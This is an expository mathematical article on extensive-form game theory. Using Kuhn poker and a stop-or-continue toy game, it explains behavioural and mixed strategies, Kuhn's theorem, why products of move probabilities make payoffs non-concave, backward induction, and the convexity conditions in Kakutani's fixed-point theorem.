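# Non-convex payoffs in behavioural strategies and the cost of reducing game trees to normal form

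## Game trees, strategies and the probability of reaching an ending

An extensive-form game is a mathematical description of people making decisions one after another, written out as a tree. Each branching point is where somebody has to move, each branch is a move open to them, and each tip is an ending with a payoff for every player. Poker, chess, auctions and wage negotiations can all be described this way. John von Neumann worked with an early version in 1928, and Harold Kuhn gave the definition its general form in 1953.

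Play in a game tree reaches an ending only by passing through every move on the way, so the probability of reaching that ending is the product of the probabilities of those moves. A payoff built from such products is not concave, and standard maximisation methods rely on concavity. The traditional solution is to list every complete plan a player could follow and let the player choose among the plans before the game starts. This removes the products, but the resulting table grows exponentially with the size of the tree.

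### The tree and what the players know

A history is a sequence of moves starting at the root of the tree, and a terminal history is one that reaches an ending. After every non-terminal history, either one of the players or chance moves. Chance is a fictitious player that has no payoffs and moves with fixed, known probabilities. It represents random events such as card shuffles and dice rolls. Player i's payoff function uᵢ assigns a number uᵢ(z) to each terminal history z.

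Players often do not know exactly where in the tree they are. An information set is a group of decision points that the player to move cannot tell apart. All the points in it must offer the same moves, since otherwise the player could use the available moves to tell some of them apart.

A running example in *Foundations of extensive-form games* (Farina, 2024) is a tiny version of poker that Kuhn invented. The deck holds a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player stakes $1, and chance deals each of them one card, so there are six possible deals, each with probability 1/6. Player 1 checks or bets another dollar. After a bet, player 2 folds or calls. After a check, player 2 either checks, which leads to a showdown, or bets, and then player 1 folds or calls. A player 1 who holds the Queen cannot tell whether the opponent has the Jack or the King, so the two corresponding points of the tree form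 one information set. The game has twelve information sets, six for each player.

Information sets can also represent simultaneous moves. *Games with Missing Information* (Strass, 2026) models a penalty kick by having the goalkeeper move first in the tree and putting both of the kicker's decision points in a single information set. The kicker then chooses without knowing which way the goalkeeper jumps, so the order of the two moves in the tree makes no difference.

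Most of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that a player never forgets what they knew or did earlier in the game. Formally, player i's record of a history lists, in order, the information sets at which player i has moved and the move made at each. Player i has perfect recall if any two histories in the same information set of player i have the same record. The simplest failure is a player who goes left or right and then has to move again without remembering which way they went. Strass gives a less obvious example. Player 1 goes left or right, player 2 sees this and answers A or B, and player 2 then moves again, remembering their answer but not player 1's move. After answer A, the two possible histories give player 2 the same list of moves (just A) but different lists of information sets, which is why the definition includes both. Farina's definition compares only the moves, which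 is equivalent if moves at different information sets have different names.

Under perfect recall, no path through the tree can cross the same information set twice, because the player's record would be longer at the second crossing than at the first.

The smallest game in which products cause trouble has one player and no chance moves. The player first chooses to stop, for a payoff of 1, or to continue. After continuing, they choose good, for a payoff of 2, or bad, for a payoff of 0. The game has two information sets of one point each, three terminal histories, and trivially perfect recall. The player should obviously continue and then choose good, so any difficulty in the example must come from the way the problem is written down.

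### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

A pure strategy fixes one definite move for each of a player's information sets. The stop-or-continue game has four:

- stop, good
- stop, bad
- continue, good
- continue, bad

A strategy must specify a move at every point where the player might have to choose, so even the two strategies that begin with "stop" include a move at a point that the player's own first move prevents play from reaching.

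Players can randomise in two ways. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over pure strategies, from which the player draws a complete plan before the game begins and then follows it. A behavioural strategy is a separate probability distribution over moves at each information set, and the player draws each move independently when they have to make it. In the stop-or-continue game, a mixed strategy consists of four probabilities that sum to 1, while a behavioural strategy needs two numbers, the probability x of continuing and the probability y of choosing good after continuing.

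Behavioural strategies are closer than mixed strategies to how people think about playing a game. A poker player thinks about how often to bluff with a Jack, not about how to assign probabilities to complete plans covering every card and every bet.

### Reach probabilities and expected payoff

Suppose every player has settled on a behavioural strategy, and write β for the whole collection. Take a terminal history z made up of the moves a₁, a₂, …, a_L. The probability that play ends at z, its reach probability, is the product of the probabilities of the moves along the way:

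ω(z | β) = β(a₁) · β(a₂) · … · β(a_L)

Here β(aₖ) is the probability that the player moving at that point, or chance, assigns to the move aₖ. *A Characterization of Nash Equilibrium in Behavioral Strategies through Local Sequential Rationality* (Cao and Dang, 2025) starts from this formula, which holds for any history, terminal or not.

From the standpoint of one player i, it pays to sort the terms of the product by who controls them:

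ω(z | β) = rᵢ(z) · r₋ᵢ(z) · c(z)

The factor rᵢ(z) is the product of the probabilities of player i's moves on the path, r₋ᵢ(z) is the product for the other players' moves, and c(z) is the product for the chance moves. A factor with no moves in it equals 1. The factor rᵢ(z) is called a realisation weight, and a player's realisation plan lists these weights for all of their sequences of moves.

In one ending of Kuhn's poker, player 1 is dealt the Jack and player 2 the King, player 1 checks, player 2 bets and player 1 folds. If player 1 checks a Jack with probability 2/3 and folds it to a bet with probability 9/10, and player 2 always bets a King after a check, then player 1's realisation weight is 2/3 · 9/10 = 3/5, the opponent's factor is 1, chance's factor is 1/6, and the reach probability is 1/10. Which factors count as a player's own and which as "the others" depends on the player being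 considered. In a three-player tree of Cao and Dang's, one history has probability 2/7 · β¹(y) · β²(e) · β³(F), where the superscripts identify the players. The 2/7 is chance's factor for every player, but β²(e) is player 2's own factor and part of "the others" for players 1 and 3.

The expected payoff of player i is the sum over all endings of payoff times reach probability:

uᵢ(β) = Σ uᵢ(z) · ω(z | β), summed over all terminal histories z

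If the other players' strategies stay fixed, then r₋ᵢ(z) and c(z) are just numbers, and player i can influence the sum only through the realisation weights rᵢ(z). In the stop-or-continue game there are no other players and no chance moves, so the realisation weights are the whole of the reach probabilities:

| Ending | Payoff | Reach probability |
|---|---|---|
| stop | 1 | 1 − x |
| continue, good | 2 | xy |
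| continue, bad | 0 | x(1 − y) |

The probabilities add up to 1, as they should, and the expected payoff is

u(x, y) = 1 · (1 − x) + 2 · xy + 0 · x(1 − y) = 1 − x + 2xy.

A player who always stops gets 1 whatever y is. Always continuing and then choosing good gives 2, and tossing a fair coin at both points gives an expected payoff of 1 − 1/2 + 2 · 1/4 = 1. The player gets the payoff of 2 only by continuing and then choosing good, which happens with probability xy, so this ending contributes 2xy to the expected payoff.

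### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

A best response of player i to the others' strategies is a strategy that maximises uᵢ given those strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a collection of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest. Cao and Dang write this condition for behavioural strategies as uᵢ(β\*) ≥ uᵢ(βᵢ, β\*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative βᵢ, where β\*₋ᵢ denotes the other players' strategies in the equilibrium β\*. They call this global rationality, because the alternatives include strategies that change the player's behaviour at several information sets at once.

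The penalty kick illustrates the definition with two players. The kicker gets 1 and the keeper −1 if they choose different sides, and the payoffs are reversed if they choose the same side. If the keeper jumps left half the time, the kicker expects 0 from kicking to either side, so every kicker strategy is a best response, including an even mixture. The same holds with the roles exchanged, so a pair of even mixtures is an equilibrium. More generally, a mixed strategy is a best response exactly when every pure strategy it uses with positive probability is also a best response, a fact that von Stengel (1999) credits to John Nash in *Computing Equilibria for Two-Person Games*.

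With a single player, a Nash equilibrium is a strategy that maximizes the expected payoff. In the stop-or-continue game, it is x = 1, y = 1, with payoff 2. No strategy can do better, since no ending has a higher payoff.

### Kuhn's theorem

A player using a mixed strategy draws a whole plan in advance and so can correlate their moves at different information sets, while a player using a behavioural strategy randomises separately at each information set and cannot. Two strategies of one player are realisation-equivalent if they give every point of the tree the same reach probability, whatever the other players do. Kuhn proved in 1953 that in a finite game every mixed strategy of a player with perfect recall has a realisation-equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has a realisation-equivalent mixed one.

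Going from behavioural to mixed is a matter of multiplying. The probability of a pure strategy is the product, over all the player's information sets, of the probabilities that the behavioural strategy gives to the moves in that plan. With x = 3/4 and y = 2/3 in the stop-or-continue game:

| Pure strategy | Probability |
|---|---|
| stop, good | 1/4 · 2/3 = 1/6 |
| stop, bad | 1/4 · 1/3 = 1/12 |
| continue, good | 3/4 · 2/3 = 1/2 |
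| continue, bad | 3/4 · 1/3 = 1/4 |

The mixed strategy ends at "stop" with probability 1/6 + 1/12 = 1/4 and at "continue, good" with probability 1/2, just as the behavioural one does. Both have an expected payoff of 5/4. This direction requires only that no path crosses an information set twice, which is a weaker condition than perfect recall.

In the other direction the rule is a ratio. A mixed strategy has realisation weights too: the weight of a sequence of the player's own moves is the total probability of all the pure strategies that prescribe those moves. The behavioural probability of a move at an information set is then

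(weight of the moves leading to the information set, followed by this move) ÷ (weight of the moves leading to the information set).

One mixed strategy puts 1/4 on "stop, good", 0 on "stop, bad", 1/2 on "continue, good" and 1/4 on "continue, bad". The probability of continuing is x = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The probability of continuing and then choosing good is 1/2, so y = (1/2) ÷ (3/4) = 2/3. Adding up all the plans that contain "good" would give 3/4, which is wrong because it includes the 1/4 on "stop, good", and that plan has no bearing on what happens after continuing. If the denominator is zero, as it is for a player who always stops, play never reaches the information set and any probabilities will do there.

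This mixed strategy differs from the one in the table above, yet both give x = 3/4 and y = 2/3. Converting a mixed strategy to behavioural form and back therefore preserves the reach probabilities, but not necessarily the strategy itself. Strass gives a two-player example in which the conversion loses a correlation. Player 2 sees whether player 1 went left or right, then picks A or B on the left, C or D on the right. If player 2 draws "A and C" or "B and D" with probability 1/2 each, the two choices are correlated. The behavioural strategy that picks evenly on each side makes them independent, and amounts to a mixed strategy with probability 1/4 on each of the four plans. The two strategies are still realisation-equivalent, because a single play visits only one side and the correlation therefore doesn't affect the probability of reaching any ending.

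The proof of the ratio rule is short. By perfect recall, all the points in an information set have the same record of the player's own moves behind them, so "the weight of the moves leading to the information set" is one number and not several. Now follow a path on which the player makes the moves m₁, m₂, …, m_ℓ, and write r for the weights under the mixed strategy. The behavioural strategy gives the path the weight

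r(m₁)/1 · r(m₁, m₂)/r(m₁) · … · r(m₁, …, m_ℓ)/r(m₁, …, m_ℓ₋₁).

Each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving r(m₁, …, m_ℓ), the weight under the mixed strategy. (If one of the weights is zero, the behavioural strategy gives probability zero to the move where this first happens, and both weights for the path are zero.) The other players' factor and chance's factor are the same in both cases, so the reach probabilities agree.

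Without perfect recall, the first step of the argument fails, and the theorem can fail too. Strass gives the example of a player who goes left or right, forgets which, and then chooses A or B. The mixed strategy that plays "left, B" with probability 2/5 and "right, A" with probability 3/5 has no behavioural equivalent. An equivalent would have to give "left, A" probability zero, so the player would either never go left or never choose A. But then "left, B" or "right, A" would also have probability zero.

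For a player with perfect recall, the choice between behavioural and mixed strategies makes no strategic difference. Expected payoffs depend only on the probability of reaching each ending, so realisation-equivalent strategies give every player the same payoffs, and a best response among the behavioural strategies is also a best response among the mixed ones. Only the payoff formula changes. In the stop-or-continue game, the payoff is 1 − x + 2xy in the behavioural probabilities. In the mixed probabilities, it is the probability of "stop, good", plus that of "stop, bad", plus twice that of "continue, good", with no products of probabilities.

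### Convex sets and concave functions

A set of points is convex if, for any two points in it, the whole straight segment between them lies in it too. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A function f on a convex set is convex if, for any two points a and b and any number t between 0 and 1,

f((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)f(a) + tf(b),

that is, if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. It is concave if the inequality holds with ≥ in place of ≤, so that the graph never dips below such a line. A linear function is both.

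Concavity makes maximisation manageable because every local maximum of a concave function is also a global maximum. Suppose a is a local maximum, so that no nearby point has a higher value, and suppose f(b) > f(a) for some distant point b. By concavity, the value at (1 − s)a + sb, for any s strictly between 0 and 1, is at least (1 − s)f(a) + sf(b), which is more than f(a). Some of these points are arbitrarily close to a, so a cannot be a local maximum. A method that keeps taking small uphill steps therefore cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not global. Without concavity it can. The function t² on the interval from −1 to 2, for example, has a local maximum of 1 at t = −1, but its global maximum is 4, at t = 2.

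Minimisation needs a convex function instead. Maximising a concave function or minimising a convex one over a convex set is a convex optimisation problem. This explains a usage in the literature that can confuse newcomers. Cao and Dang, for instance, call the payoff a nonconvex function of the player's behavioural strategy, although the player is maximising and the difficulty is that the payoff is not concave.

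A player's behavioural strategies form a convex set, as Farina (2021) points out in *Representation of strategies in tree-form decision spaces*, because the player chooses a probability distribution at each information set independently of the others. For stop-or-continue, this set is the square of all pairs (x, y) with both numbers between 0 and 1. The obstacle is instead the payoff on that square, 1 − x + 2xy, which is not concave because of the product xy.

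## Why multiplying probabilities destroys concavity

The stop-or-continue payoff is one case of a general fact. If a player has perfect recall and the other players' strategies stay fixed, the player's expected payoff is concave in their behavioural strategy only if it is affine (linear plus a constant). This is because the payoff is affine in the probabilities at any single information set, and a function with that property cannot curve downwards in one direction without curving upwards in another.

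### One information set at a time

With the other players' strategies fixed, each ending z contributes K(z) · rᵢ(z) to player i's expected payoff, where K(z) = uᵢ(z) · r₋ᵢ(z) · c(z) is a constant and rᵢ(z) is player i's realisation weight. Under perfect recall, a path crosses each information set at most once, so rᵢ(z) contains at most one probability from each of player i's information sets, and none of them is squared.

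Now pick one information set I and hold the player's probabilities everywhere else fixed. Endings whose paths avoid I contribute a constant. Every other ending lies behind exactly one move a at I, and it contributes β(a) times something that does not depend on the probabilities at I. Adding up gives

uᵢ = A + Σ β(a) · B(a), summed over the moves a at I,

where A and the B(a) depend on what the player does elsewhere but not on what they do at I. The payoff is therefore multi-affine: affine in each information set's block of probabilities when the other blocks are held fixed. Cao and Dang build their characterisation of equilibrium on this property. They replace the single nonconvex best-response condition with a separate condition at each information set, where the payoff function is linear.

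The word "multilinear" has more than one use. In *The Complexity of Proper Equilibrium in Extensive-Form and Polytope Games* (2026), a utility is multilinear if it is affine in each player's whole strategy while the other players' strategies stay fixed. This holds when strategies are written as realisation weights. With behavioural probabilities, the utility satisfies only a weaker condition: it is affine in the probabilities at each information set while those at all other information sets stay fixed. It therefore need not be concave in a player's whole strategy.

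The argument uses perfect recall only to rule out crossing an information set twice. If a player can cross one twice without noticing, which *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) calls absentmindedness, the payoff can contain squared terms, and then the general fact fails. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (Leon, Sakos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an absent-minded taxi driver whose payoff, 4x − 3x², is concave but not affine.

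### The zero trace

Second derivatives measure how a function curves. For a function of several variables, they form a square table H, called the Hessian, whose entry H_pq is the derivative with respect to the p-th variable and then the q-th. Along a straight line in direction d, the second derivative is the sum of H_pq · d_p · d_q over all p and q. A smooth function is concave if and only if this sum is never positive, at any point and in any direction.

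The probabilities at an information set sum to 1, so they cannot all vary freely. The usual remedy is to write one probability at each information set as 1 minus the sum of the others, as with x and y in the stop-or-continue game. The payoff stays affine in each block.

The second derivatives of an affine function are zero, so H_pq = 0 whenever p and q belong to the same information set. Every diagonal entry of H is therefore zero, and so is their sum, the trace. Because H is symmetric, its trace is also the sum of its eigenvalues, which are the second derivatives along mutually perpendicular directions. Since the eigenvalues sum to zero, either they are all zero, in which case H is zero, or at least one is positive and at least one is negative.

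The same conclusion follows without eigenvalues. Suppose some entry H_pq has a nonzero value h. Then p and q belong to different information sets, and H_pp = H_qq = 0. Raising both variables at the same rate gives a second derivative of 2h, and raising one while lowering the other at that rate gives −2h. One of these is positive and the other negative, so the payoff is neither concave nor convex.

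A concave payoff must therefore have H = 0 wherever all the moves have positive probability. Its slopes are then constant, so it is affine.

This also makes concavity easy to check. Leon and colleagues call a game concave if each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy whatever the others do, and they prove that testing this is NP-hard for general polynomial payoffs of degree three or more. For a multi-affine payoff it is enough to multiply everything out and look for a product of two of the player's own probabilities. One of their examples has the payoff

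10x₁x₂ + 2x₁y + 2x₂y − 6x₁ − 6x₂ − 2y + 1

for player 1, who controls x₁ and x₂, while the opponent controls y. (Player 1 forgets something in this game but never crosses an information set twice, so the argument still applies.) Player 1's Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and 10 in the other two places, so its eigenvalues are 10 and −10. When Leon and colleagues ran their numerical test for monotonicity, a stricter property than concavity, it returned about 10 where a monotone game would need a value of at most zero. They then computed the nearest game that passes, and its payoff has no x₁x₂ term.

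### The stop-or-continue game again

For u(x, y) = 1 − x + 2xy, the slope in x is −1 + 2y and the slope in y is 2x. Differentiating again gives

H = ( 0 2 ; 2 0 ),

where the semicolon separates the rows. Multiplying H by the direction (1, 1) gives (2, 2), so one eigenvalue is +2. Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (−2, 2), so the other is −2. The payoff is convex along the line y = x, where it equals 1 − t + 2t² at x = t, and concave along the line y = 1 − x, where it equals 1 + t − 2t²:

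| x = t | Payoff when y = x | Payoff when y = 1 − x |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1/4 | 0.875 | 1.125 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3/4 | 1.375 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |

(The second derivatives in t are +4 and −4 instead of +2 and −2 because a unit step in t moves the point a distance of √2.)

The curvature comes from the product of x and y in the payoff, 1 + 2x(y − 1/2). Continuing yields 2y − 1 more than stopping, so it is better only if the player will choose good more than half the time. The benefit of choosing good more often is proportional to x, because the player must continue to reach that choice. Raising either probability therefore increases the gain from raising the other. When both rise together, the payoff has increasing returns, which a concave function cannot have.

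The payoff is not even quasi-concave, the weaker condition that some theorems on the existence of equilibrium require in place of concavity. A function is quasi-concave if its value anywhere on a segment is at least the smaller of its values at the two ends. The strategies (0, 0) and (1, 1/2) both give a payoff of 1, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/4) gives 1 − 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. The strategies that give at least 1 are those with x = 0 or y ≥ 1/2. They form the upper half of the square plus its left edge, which is not a convex set. In some games even the set of best responses is not convex.

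The midpoint does worse than both ends because averaging two behavioural strategies differs from tossing a coin between them. *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) calls such a coin toss a mixed-behaviour strategy, meaning a probability distribution over finitely many behavioural strategies. Its expected payoff is the average of theirs, here 1. By the ratio rule from Kuhn's theorem, the equivalent behavioural strategy has x = 1/2. The total probability of continuing and then choosing good is 1/2 · 0 + 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4, so y = (1/4) ÷ (1/2) = 1/2. The coin toss is therefore equivalent to (1/2, 1/2), which also has expected payoff 1. The midpoint, (1/2, 1/4), has a lower y because averaging the probabilities counts in full the choice of bad that (0, 0) makes at a point it never reaches, while the coin toss gives that choice no weight.

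### Which products appear

A product of probabilities can destroy concavity in a player's payoff only if it multiplies the player's own probabilities together. In the penalty kick, if the kicker goes left with probability p and the keeper with probability q, the kicker's expected payoff is −(2p − 1)(2q − 1). This contains the product pq, but the kicker does not control q, and for any fixed q the payoff is a straight line in p, which is concave.

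A product of two of the player's own probabilities can appear only if some path passes through both information sets. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020), in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall*, give this structure an exact form. They take one-player games with two moves at each information set and pick an information set that no other precedes. If the player goes left there with probability x, the payoff is

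x · f₀ + (1 − x) · f₁ + f₂,

where f₀ collects the endings that follow the left move, f₁ those that follow the right move, and f₂ those whose paths avoid the information set. Under perfect recall these three functions have no variables in common. If an information set could follow both left and right, the player would have forgotten which way they went. So x can form products with later probabilities in f₀ and f₁ but never with anything in f₂, and no probability in f₀ ever multiplies one in f₁. The functions f₀, f₁ and f₂ break up in the same way. Gimbert and colleagues also prove the converse, that any polynomial which comes apart like this all the way down is the payoff of some one-player game with perfect recall. In the stop-or-continue game, with x the probability of continuing, f₀ = 2y, f₁ = 1 and f₂ = 0.

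Products can also cancel. If good and bad both had a payoff of 2, the expected payoff would be 1 − x + 2xy + 2x(1 − y) = 1 + x, which is affine even though the tree has not changed.

An information set is *initial* if the player has not moved before reaching it. For fixed strategies of the other players, the payoff is therefore affine if and only if it does not depend on the player's probabilities at any non-initial information set.

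Every path through a non-initial information set J contains the same earlier moves by the player. Shifting a little probability from one move at J to another therefore changes the payoff by the realisation weight of those earlier moves times a function of what the player does after J. If this change is ever nonzero, it is not constant, because it vanishes when the player gives one of the earlier moves probability zero, so the payoff is not affine. If the change is always zero for every such J, the payoff depends only on the probabilities at initial information sets. No path passes through two of those, so the payoff contains no products of the player's move probabilities.

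In Kuhn's poker, player 2 moves exactly once on every path, so all six of player 2's information sets are initial and player 2's payoff is affine. The diagram of player 1's decisions in *Online Convex Optimization for Sequential Decision Processes and Extensive-Form Games* (Farina, Kroer and Sandholm, 2018) has three separate branches, one for each card, and player 1 may have to move twice on each. Let p be the probability of checking with a given card and f the probability of folding it to a bet. The product pf can appear in player 1's payoff, but no product links two different cards.

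The coefficient of pf is easy to work out. Folding loses $1, while calling wins or loses $2, so folding instead of calling gains $1 against a better card and costs $3 against a worse one. Each deal has probability 1/6. Write b_J, b_Q and b_K for the probabilities that player 2 bets a Jack, Queen or King after a check. Player 2's equilibrium strategy has b_J = 1/3, b_Q = 0 and b_K = 1, which gives the last column:

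| Player 1's card | Coefficient of pf | Against the equilibrium strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | (b_Q + b_K)/6 | 1/6 |
| Queen | (b_K − 3b_J)/6 | 0 |
| King | −(b_J + b_Q)/2 | −1/6 |

Against this opponent, the Jack and the King each add a pair of eigenvalues, +1/6 and −1/6, to player 1's Hessian. The sign of the coefficient does not matter, because either sign gives one positive and one negative eigenvalue. With the Queen, the coefficient of the product is zero, because player 2 bluffs just often enough to make player 1 indifferent between folding and calling. If player 2 never bet after a check, all three coefficients would be zero and player 1's payoff would be affine. So whether a player's payoff is concave can depend on the opponent's strategy as well as on the tree.

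### Long chains

The failure of concavity gets worse as the player has to make more moves in a row. Suppose the player faces a chain of D information sets and either carries on or gives up at each one. The payoff is 1 if the player carries on every time and 0 otherwise. If x_k is the probability of carrying on at the k-th information set, the expected payoff is the product x₁ · x₂ · … · x_D.

A player who would never carry on gets 0, and one who always does gets 1. The average of the two payoffs is 1/2. The midpoint between the two strategies carries on with probability 1/2 at every point and pays 2 to the power −D:

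| D | Payoff at the midpoint | Average of the two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 1/2 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 1/2 |
| 20 | 1/1,048,576 | 1/2 |

With a single move there is no product, so the midpoint loses nothing, but with twenty moves its payoff is about a millionth. Tossing a coin between "never" and "always" still gives an expected payoff of 1/2. The equivalent behavioural strategy randomises only at the first point, with x₁ = 1/2 and every later probability equal to 1. A player who used the same probability at every point would need about 0.966 to get 1/2 from twenty moves.

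At a point where all D probabilities equal t, with t between 0 and 1 and D at least 2, every off-diagonal entry of the Hessian is t^(D−2). One eigenvalue is (D − 1) · t^(D−2), in the direction that raises all the probabilities together, and the other D − 1 eigenvalues are −t^(D−2). They sum to zero, as they must, but all the upward curvature is in one direction. At t = 0 with D at least 3, the Hessian is zero although the payoff is not affine, so checking the Hessian at a single point is not enough to establish concavity.

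*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019) uses the chain with D = 2 to prove the same point in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards. The program receives a reward r only after two correct actions in a row. If it takes each correct action with probability 3/4, its expected reward is 9r/16. If it takes each with probability 1/4, its expected reward is r/16. The average of these two rewards is 5r/16, but the midpoint, with both probabilities at 1/2, gives only r/4.

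The example from Agarwal and colleagues also shows that rewriting the probabilities with the softmax formula does not make the payoff concave. Learning programs often use this formula, which replaces the probabilities at a decision point with unrestricted numbers, one for each action, and recovers the probabilities by exponentiating the numbers and dividing by the total. Agarwal and colleagues choose the numbers so that their midpoint again gives probabilities of 1/2 and 1/2, and the same arithmetic shows that the payoff is not concave in the new variables. Softmax rewrites the probabilities at each decision point separately, so the payoff still multiplies probabilities from different points. Realisation weights remove this multiplication by treating each product as a single variable. In *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011), the payoff written in these weights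 has a multilinear form like that of the normal form.

### What "non-convex" means here

Researchers mostly call this "non-convex". In 2018 Farina and colleagues wrote that "the overall expected utility is nonlinear and non-convex". Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, call it "a non-convex function of the behavioral strategies of the players" and consider this a major drawback of behavioural strategies.

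Like Cao and Dang's use of the word, these statements are true but don't mention that the payoff is also not concave. A payoff that contains products of the player's own probabilities is neither convex nor concave, and neither is its negative, so minimising losses instead of maximising payoffs does not help.

"Non-convex" can also correctly describe the optimisation problem. Agarwal and colleagues call the value function non-concave, conclude that "the standard tools of convex optimization are not applicable", and call the policy optimisation problem non-convex. With two opposed players, one minimises what the other maximises, so the ideal function is convex in the minimiser's variables and concave in the maximiser's. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls stochastic games, in which two players move through a series of states, nonconvex-nonconcave,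 even when the variables are the move probabilities.

"Non-convex" describes the payoffs, not the set of behavioural strategies. The midpoint (1/2, 1/4) above is a valid strategy, but its payoff is lower than that of either strategy it averages.

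## Best responses: backward induction, non-convex solution sets and local optima

Under perfect recall, finding a best response is easy even when the payoff is not concave. However, the set of all best responses can be non-convex, and a search that improves the strategy in small steps can stop too early.

### Backward induction against fixed opponents

Against fixed opponents, player i wants to make the sum of K(z) · rᵢ(z) over all endings z as large as possible, where K(z) is again the constant uᵢ(z) · r₋ᵢ(z) · c(z). Backward induction starts with the player's last decisions and works towards the root:

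1. Walk through the tree once and compute K(z) for every ending.
2. Take an information set I after which the player never moves again. For each move at I, add up K(z) over the endings behind it. Choose the move with the largest total, and let V(I) be that total.
3. Go back to an information set whose later information sets already have values. The total for a move is now the sum of K(z) over the endings that follow it without another move by the player, plus the values V(J) of the information sets J where the player may have to move next. Again choose the largest total.
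4. Repeat until every information set has a value.

The player's highest possible payoff is the sum of V(I) over the initial information sets, plus K(z) for each ending z that the player's moves cannot affect.

In Kuhn's poker, for example, suppose player 1 holds the Queen against an opponent who, after a check, always bets a King, bets a Jack half the time and never bets a Queen. Facing a bet, this opponent calls with a King and folds a Jack. Player 1's last decision comes after player 1 checks and the opponent bets. The opponent then has the Jack with weight 1/6 · 1/2 = 1/12 or the King with weight 1/6.

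| Move | Against the Jack | Against the King | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold | −1 · 1/12 | −1 · 1/6 | −1/4 |
| Call | 2 · 1/12 | −2 · 1/6 | −1/6 |

Calling is better, so this information set has the value −1/6. One step earlier, checking is worth 1/12 from the hands where the opponent checks a Jack, plus −1/6 from the later information set, or −1/12 in total. Betting is worth 1/6 − 2/6 = −1/6. The best response with the Queen is therefore to check and then call. (These totals include the 1/3 probability of being dealt the Queen, so player 1 loses 25 cents on average each time they hold it.)

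Backward induction works despite the products of the player's own probabilities, because probabilities are never negative. In the stop-or-continue game, the payoff is (1 − x) · 1 + x · 2y. Raising y never lowers this, whatever x is, so the player can set y = 1 first and then choose x. The same reasoning works in any tree with perfect recall, because none of the player's information sets can be reached by two different moves at an earlier one. The player can therefore optimise separately after each move. *High-Dimensional Prediction for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) uses this structure to prove by induction that the procedure returns an optimal strategy and its expected payoff. The only information the procedure needs about the opponents is one number for each ending, which plays the role of K(z).

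The running time is linear in the size of the tree because each coefficient K(z) enters one sum and each move's total enters one comparison. Kuhn's poker has 30 endings, and player 1 has six information sets with two moves each, so computing player 1's best response takes 30 coefficients and six comparisons. *Automated Construction of Bounded-Loss Imperfect-Recall Abstractions in Extensive-Form Games* (2018) describes a recursive version that skips the parts of the tree that the opponents' strategies never reach.

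When a player has perfect recall, backward induction finds a best response by choosing one move at each information set, so the player always has a pure best response. If the player forgets, choosing the best move at each information set may not give a best response overall, as *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016) points out, and finding a best response is NP-hard in general.

The procedure finds a best response, not an equilibrium. In a game where everyone sees all earlier moves, applying it to all players at once does give an equilibrium, and *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that this also takes linear time. With hidden information, it generally does not give an equilibrium, because neither player's decision can be settled before the other's. The best move with the Queen above depends on how often the opponent bluffs with a Jack, and the opponent's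 best bluffing frequency depends on how often player 1 calls.

### An L-shaped set of best responses

Now change the payoffs in the stop-or-continue game to 1 for stopping, 1 for good and 0 for bad. The expected payoff becomes

u(x, y) = (1 − x) + xy = 1 − x(1 − y).

This reaches its maximum of 1 exactly when x = 0 or y = 1. The player can either stop for certain, with any plan for what would have come next, or choose good for certain, with any probability of continuing. In the square of behavioural strategies, these best responses are the left and top edges, which form an upside-down L.

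The L is not convex. The strategies (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have a payoff of 1, but their midpoint (1/2, 1/2) has a payoff of 3/4. The midpoint strategy continues half the time and then chooses bad in half of those cases, so it gets 0 with probability 1/4.

In mixed strategies, the same best responses form a convex set. A mixed strategy is a best response exactly when it puts probability zero on "continue, bad", and the average of two such strategies does too. For instance, an even mixture of "stop, bad" and "continue, good" is a best response. By the ratio rule, its behavioural equivalent is x = 1/2 and y = (1/2) ÷ (1/2) = 1, which lies on the top edge of the square.

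### Kakutani's theorem and the existence of equilibrium

The shape of this set matters for proving that games have equilibria. The usual proof considers the best-response correspondence, which takes a collection β of strategies, one per player, and returns the set of all collections in which each player's strategy is a best response to β. An equilibrium is a fixed point, meaning a β that belongs to its own set of best responses. Shizuo Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that one exists if:

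- the strategies form a closed, bounded and convex set
- every set of best responses is non-empty and convex
- the correspondence has a closed graph, so that limits of best responses are best responses to the limit

A small example shows why the theorem requires convex sets. On the interval from 0 to 1, let F(t) be {1} for t < 1/2, {0} for t > 1/2 and {0, 1} for t = 1/2. The graph of F is closed, but F has no fixed point, because no t belongs to F(t). If F(1/2) were extended to a convex set, it would contain every point between 0 and 1, so 1/2 would be a fixed point.

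Behavioural strategies in a finite game satisfy the conditions of the usual proof that an equilibrium exists, except that the best-response sets need not be convex. Cao and Dang give this as the reason the proof does not apply directly to the definition of equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The traditional solution is to convert the game to normal form, where a player's payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy. The set of best responses is therefore convex, and Kakutani's theorem gives an equilibrium in mixed strategies. By Kuhn's theorem, each player can then replace their mixed strategy with a realisation-equivalent behavioural one, which gives an equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

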